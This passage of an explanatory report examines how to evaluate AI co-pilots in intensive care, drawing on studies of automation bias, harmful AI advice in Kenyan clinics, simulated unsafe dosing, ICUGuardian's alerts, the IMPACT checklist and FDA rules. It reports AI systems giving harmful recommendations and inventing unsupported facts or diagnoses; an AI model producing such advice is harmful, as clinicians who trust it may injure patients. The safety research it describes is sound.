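| Co-pilot | Status | Problems | Actions | Red flags | Average | Passes a minimum of 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 92 | 88 | 45 | 78.8 | No |
| B | 72 | 75 | 70 | 74 | 72.8 | Yes |
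| C | 95 | 58 | 80 | 85 | 79.5 | No |

B has the lowest average but is the only one without a serious weakness. With separate scores, a hospital might still prefer C for a narrower job, such as tracking patient status alone.

RealICU's results show how much a minimum score for one task can change the outcome of an evaluation. A very modest minimum for patient status would be a macro-F1 above 0.333, the score for random guessing. GPT-5.4 with structured memory had the best score for acute problems on Gold, 86.7%, but it would fail because its macro-F1 for patient status was only 0.264. Gemini with structured memory would pass with 0.365.

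Each minimum also adds a chance of rejecting a good system through bad luck. If a co-pilot's true score is one standard error above the minimum on all four tasks, and the errors are independent, it would pass each task 84% of the time but all four only about half the time. At two standard errors above, it would pass all four 91% of the time. A hospital could accept a narrow pass on patient status, which a doctor can check against the monitor. For harmful recommendations, it should require the whole confidence interval to be on the safe side of the limit, even though this requires testing many more windows.

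## What changes when clinicians use the advice

A co-pilot that met the minimum on all four tasks would give good advice, but what happens to the patient depends on what the doctor orders. The doctor treating the invented man with septic shock would make a good decision by refusing a harmful recommendation to give another litre of fluid. A recommendation to give vasopressin would be good advice, but it would have no effect if the doctor never looked at the screen.

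Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. It can lead doctors to act on a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem missing from the model's output. Selective uptake means following only some of the advice, which protects patients only if the advice doctors ignore is the harmful part. If 4% of a model's recommendations are harmful and doctors follow half of those, 2% of all recommendations are both harmful and followed. A model that gave harmful recommendations only 2% of the time would be no safer if doctors trusted it enough to follow every recommendation.

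The engineer Dane Morey argues in *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News) that because no algorithm is perfect, people and AI together must be able to cope when the AI performs badly. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers) reports that most safety evaluations still test people and AI separately, and RealICU does too.

### Uptake in Kenyan clinics

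The Kenyan primary care clinics mentioned earlier also provide data on what clinicians did with a language model's advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied 16 clinics between July and September 2024. Most staff were clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently. They could press a button to send their notes to GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, and read its feedback during the visit. They did so in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations.

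| Finding | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Clinician changed nothing in response to the tool | 917 (62%) |
| Clinician's first notes raised a safety concern | 547 (37%) |
| Tool helped to reduce that risk, fully or partly | 118 (8.0%) |
| Clinician kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice | 362 (25%) |
| Tool made a harmful recommendation | 115 (7.8%) |
| Harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes, fully or partly | 67 (4.6%) |

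Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice, which may suggest automation bias. The comparison is uneven because the 22% appears to be 118 out of all 547 encounters with a safety concern, including some in which the tool gave no useful help. Among the 480 encounters in which it clearly gave useful help, clinicians acted on the advice in 25%.

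The 58% also partly reflects clinicians leaving their notes unchanged. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the cases that reviewers had rated as major concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician counts as following such advice by leaving the notes unchanged, which clinicians did in 62% of encounters anyway. Following helpful advice usually requires an edit. A fairer comparison would separate advice to change the plan from advice that endorses it.

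Some of the neglect was understandable. In a parallel study, clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when its answers didn't fit their setting. One type of error was flagging an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that reading can be normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. Clinicians could similarly lose confidence in an ICU co-pilot that kept flagging low oxygen in the patient with the congenital heart condition.

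The study had no comparison group without the tool, so it can't show whether patients were better off overall. A controlled trial was under way when the study was published.

These clinics differ greatly from intensive care. The patients were mostly young outpatients, often with coughs or stomach complaints, and only 1% were 60 or older. Clinicians also chose when to ask for advice, whereas a co-pilot that reassesses a patient every half hour can repeat a bad suggestion many times. If each repeat had an independent 5% chance of persuading a clinician, ten repeats would have about a 40% chance of persuading them at least once.

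### Physicians with a strong assistant

Wu and colleagues used their NOHARM cases to test AI assistance in a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases. For two cases, they could use ordinary resources such as internet search but no AI. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the other two they could use any tool. The order varied between physicians. The program that had graded the models also graded the 606 plans.

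Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many of the AI systems working alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians ever wrote to the assistant, GPT-5.4, and when they did, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Longer conversations didn't lead to better plans.

The transcripts show that GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have been better than either alone. The physicians must therefore have contributed useful actions that the model missed.

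That calculation probably overstates what better teamwork would achieve. The grader penalised doctors' omissions as strictly as the models', and a busy doctor may not write down routine counselling. Adding every suggestion is also a poor rule for intensive care, where two treatments for low blood pressure can each be reasonable alone but dangerous together.

The study didn't directly test automation bias, because nobody planted errors in GPT-5.4's answers. Wu and colleagues argue that the bias could get worse as systems improve, because doctors who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one. They are especially concerned about omissions, since an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks like a complete one. A doctor can reject an absurd dose on the screen but will notice a missing antibiotic only by working through the case independently.

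Wu and colleagues warn that results from these outpatient cases may not apply to hospital inpatients. In an ICU, the doctor would have less time to read the advice and more reason to act on it immediately.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ICU

The most direct test with intensive care doctors took place in a simulation suite in London. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 ICU physicians each assess six patients with sepsis. The room contained a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The procedure for each patient had four steps:

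1. The physician examined the patient and prescribed fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour.
2. A screen showed a dose recommendation, supposedly from an AI system.
3. The physician prescribed again.
4. The physician decided whether to stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, the researchers invented the recommendations and showed each physician four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe ratings 93% of the time.

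Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe dose recommendations, so 13 of the 76 would have gone ahead. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure isn't comparable with the 29% because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose.

In practice, unsafe advice should be much rarer than one recommendation in three. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did here, they would reject about 42 of the 50 unsafe recommendations and 276 of the 950 safe ones, so most of the advice they rejected would be safe. Rejecting safe advice needn't harm anyone, because a doctor's own dose may be just as good, but it would lose much of the benefit of a system that advised better than doctors.

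Doctors may also stop a dose and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

If a doctor planned 0.2 micrograms of norepinephrine, saw a recommendation of 0.6 and settled on 0.3, the advice had an influence of 0.25, because the doctor moved a quarter of the way towards it. This measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But unsafe recommendations are further from the doctor's own plan, so the same relative influence can mean a larger change in dose. Norepinephrine doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. These averages include the doctors who accepted the unsafe dose, so they don't show how much the others changed their doses.

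Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 physicians. When the advice was unsafe, these physicians looked at the AI screen more often, but they didn't look more often at the AI's explanations, the monitor or the chart. They seem to have recognised a strange dose from experience. Experience would be a much weaker defence for the woman with the brain haemorrhage, because a routine dose of mannitol looks normal and only her sodium and osmolality show the danger.

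Physicians also asked for a second opinion more often after seeing an unsafe recommendation (57% of trials) than before seeing any recommendation (40%). Junior physicians asked more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%). For one unsafe case per physician, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the physician's decision about stopping the dose. Two physicians, both junior, changed their minds and let the unsafe dose through.

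The 83% is probably higher than it would be in a real intensive care unit. Festor and colleagues point out that extreme doses are easy to spot, and they put the physicians under no time pressure. They had also told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively, which gave them good reason to be suspicious.

### ICUGuardian in replayed records

*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, published in November 2026, tests a current system, ICUGuardian, on real ICU records instead of using invented advice. A program replays each stay hour by hour, moving only forward. ICUGuardian bases its alerts on what the record contained by that hour, and physicians can pause the replay to ask questions. The replay leaves out free-text notes and discharge codes, which could reveal how the stay ended.

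ICUGuardian anticipated more treatments with fewer alerts than language models working alone, and its answers to questions had fewer hard failures. But its rate of invented facts and unsupported diagnoses alone was 5.7%, within the range of 5.0% to 18.9% for the five single models.

Three physicians with nine, seven and four years of experience rated ICUGuardian's answers to their own questions. They found 44.0% of the answers directly usable, compared with 35.7% for the same underlying model used alone. But ICUGuardian's share varied from 18.9% for one physician to 78.9% for another. The gap between these two physicians was about seven times the gap between the systems, so a hospital that relied on one enthusiastic doctor's opinion could badly misjudge the tool. Some of the variation may come from the questions, since each physician chose their own.

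ICUGuardian gave 271 treatment alerts over 317.5 patient-days, which suggests a workload of about ten alerts a day in a 12-bed unit. Of these, 128 (47%) were for a treatment the patient never received during the recorded stay, although 83 of the 128 coincided with a relevant abnormality, such as low blood pressure for a vasopressor alert. The 100 stays contained more such events than usual, so an ordinary unit would probably see a different number of alerts.

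Replay can't show whether those 128 alerts were false. The patient may have recovered without treatment, or treatment might have helped. The record continues the same way regardless of the alert, so the study measures what physicians think of the advice but not what would happen if they acted on it.

### Studies with live patients

A tool can do well on old records and still harm patients. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on retrospective data but worsened outcomes once it was in use.

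Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of Vision-Language Model-Driven Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Framework* comes closer to an ICU co-pilot. It covers patients at three sites, in Minnesota, Florida and Arizona, and includes clinicians in the hospital's tele-ICU, who monitor intensive care patients remotely. A language model writes patient summaries from live data, and the researchers assess the summaries' accuracy, usefulness and usability. Mayo Clinic lists no publications from the study so far. Good summaries could help clinicians understand a patient's status and acute problems, but evaluating them wouldn't show whether the model can safely recommend treatment.

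Older prediction software has more evidence, though it comes from general hospital patients. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) followed 9,938 patients at one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022. An intervention built around a model that predicts deterioration was associated with a reduction of 10.4 percentage points in the combined risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

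Using that outcome would have led to almost the opposite conclusion about the New Jersey alarm system. Rapid response calls there rose by 12 points while deaths fell, because the system was designed to bring a team to the bedside sooner. A call can mean that care failed or that the warning worked. Researchers therefore have to decide which events count as harm before the study starts, and it is safer to count deaths and organ failure separately from the staff's response.

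### The IMPACT framework

Hospitals that want to judge advice by hand have a new checklist for intensive care. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, May 2026) lists 21 items in six domains. The last column of the table below matches the domains to RealICU's tasks.

| Domain | Items | Closest RealICU task |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Clear goals; clinical relevance; use of evidence; clarity and consistency | None in particular |
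| Mastery | Correct clinical reasoning; openness about uncertainty; ethical standards | None in particular |
| Precision | Accuracy; up-to-date knowledge; specific recommendations; bias | Recommended actions |
| Applicability | Practical steps; feasibility; suitability for the ICU setting | Recommended actions |
| Comprehensiveness | Full scenario; coverage of organ systems; benefits and harms; the patient's values | Acute problems; partly red-flag actions |
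| Timeliness | Recognising urgency; order of priority; timing and reassessment | Acute problems; recommended actions |

The framework covers recommended actions thoroughly and acute problems fairly well, but no item is about whether the patient is improving, stable or deteriorating. It addresses harm mainly in the item on balancing benefits and harms, and no item requires a list of treatments to avoid. Advice to give the woman with the haemorrhage routine mannitol would lose marks on accuracy, reasoning and harms. But the advice could be clear, specific and practical, so a hospital that added up the items could still give it a good score.

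Yeh and colleagues developed the items over 13 months, starting from older tools for judging health information. A panel of 58 people from 12 countries and regions reviewed the draft, and 42 of them voted in a single round. An item stayed if at least 30 voters called it necessary and at least 80% rated it relevant. The necessity rule corresponds to a content validity ratio of 0.43:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{N_e - N/2}{N/2} = \frac{30 - 21}{21} \approx 0.43$$

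*N<sub>e</sub>* is the number of voters who called the item necessary and *N* is the total number of voters. Three items failed: mechanistic understanding, alternative options and next-step planning, which fell one vote short. The steering committee removed them because it judged that they overlapped with other items.

The vote shows what this panel values, and 25 of the 42 voters were from Taiwan. It doesn't show that high-scoring advice leads to better care, and Yeh and colleagues have not yet linked scores to patient outcomes. They cite *Enhancing large language model clinical support information*, which used GPT-4o and MIMIC-IV records, as an application of the framework. That study also tested advice on old records, and no clinician acted on the advice.

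### US rules for urgent advice

In the United States, the regulation of decision support software depends partly on whether a clinician has a realistic chance to check its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some of this software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies that exclusion. The agency issued the current version on 29 January 2026, and the recommendations in it aren't legally binding.

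Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion, and an ICU co-pilot would have trouble meeting at least two. Criterion 3 covers software that supports a health professional or offers recommendations. Software does not meet this criterion if it "provides a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive", as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* quotes the FDA. "Start vasopressin now" and "avoid further mannitol" both look like specific directives.

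Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA used to treat time-critical advice as a failure of criterion 3. In 2026, it moved that limit to criterion 4, reasoning that professionals may not have time for independent review when a decision is time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach hasn't changed and notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The National Law Review found wording that still ties time-critical software to criterion 3, and notes that the FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only clinically appropriate option.

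RealICU's recommended actions and red flags concern the next hour or less, so software that provided them would very likely count as a medical device. A status label is harder to classify, but one meant to bring a doctor to the bedside at once would have the same problem with criterion 4. Listing several options instead of one might help meet criterion 3, but it wouldn't give the doctor more time.

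Having enough time doesn't guarantee that clinicians will check the advice, though the concern about time is reasonable. The physicians in Festor's study had no time limit, and they still didn't look back at the patient's data more often after seeing unsafe advice.

The rules for generative AI may change. A discussion paper from the FDA (2026) in August asked for views on how to assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments by early November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

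### A prospective test of all four tasks

A prospective test should begin with a silent phase, in which the co-pilot reads live records but clinicians can't see its output. This exposes practical faults, such as laboratory results that arrive late. It also prevents correct warnings from looking false because clinicians acted on them and averted the predicted event. Physicians who see only the record up to the time of the advice should rate both the co-pilot's advice and the team's actual orders, without knowing which is which.

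If the silent results are good enough, some units can start seeing the advice while others continue as before, with the order chosen at random. Randomising individual patients would work less well, because a doctor who learns something from the co-pilot at one bed will use it at the next. In a sample of windows, doctors should write down their own plan before seeing the advice, as they did in Festor's simulation, so that researchers can measure the influence of good and bad advice separately. They should not do this every time, because committing to a plan first may itself reduce automation bias.

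| Task | During silent running | Once clinicians see the advice | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient status | Missed deteriorations; false alarms per patient-day; lead over the team's own recognition | Whether the doctor's view changes; time until someone examines the patient | Hours of untreated low blood pressure or oxygen |
| Acute problems | Real problems found before the team documented them; false entries | Entries accepted or dismissed; minutes spent checking them | Time to treatment; harm from tests and treatments for false problems |
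| Recommended actions | Ratings of the advice and of the team's orders; needed actions left out | Orders before and after the advice; reasons for overrides; delays while waiting for advice or a second opinion | Days on organ support; complications; deaths |
| Red-flag actions | Dangerous orders it would have caught; unnecessary warnings per patient-day | Orders cancelled; warnings overridden; needed treatments withheld | Injuries from the flagged treatments and from withholding needed ones |

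Each override should be recorded with a reason and reviewed later, because an override can make the system safer, as when a doctor rejects advice to give fluid to a patient whose lungs are full of fluid, but the system is useless if doctors dismiss every message. The log should also show whether anyone opened the advice, so that researchers can distinguish advice that was rejected from advice that nobody read.

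Such a test can measure how doctors respond to advice long before it can measure an effect on deaths. Researchers need about 96 harmful recommendations to estimate, to within ten percentage points, how often doctors follow them. If 5% of recommendations are harmful, researchers would have to review about 1,900 to find that many. Safety reviewers would have to read severely harmful recommendations as they appeared and step in, which would slightly reduce the measured harm. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 12% to 11% would need about 16,000 patients in each group, and more once it allowed for similarities between patients in the same unit. The co-pilot's model, prompts and memory would have to stay fixed throughout each phase, because an update could change both the advice and how readily doctors follow it.
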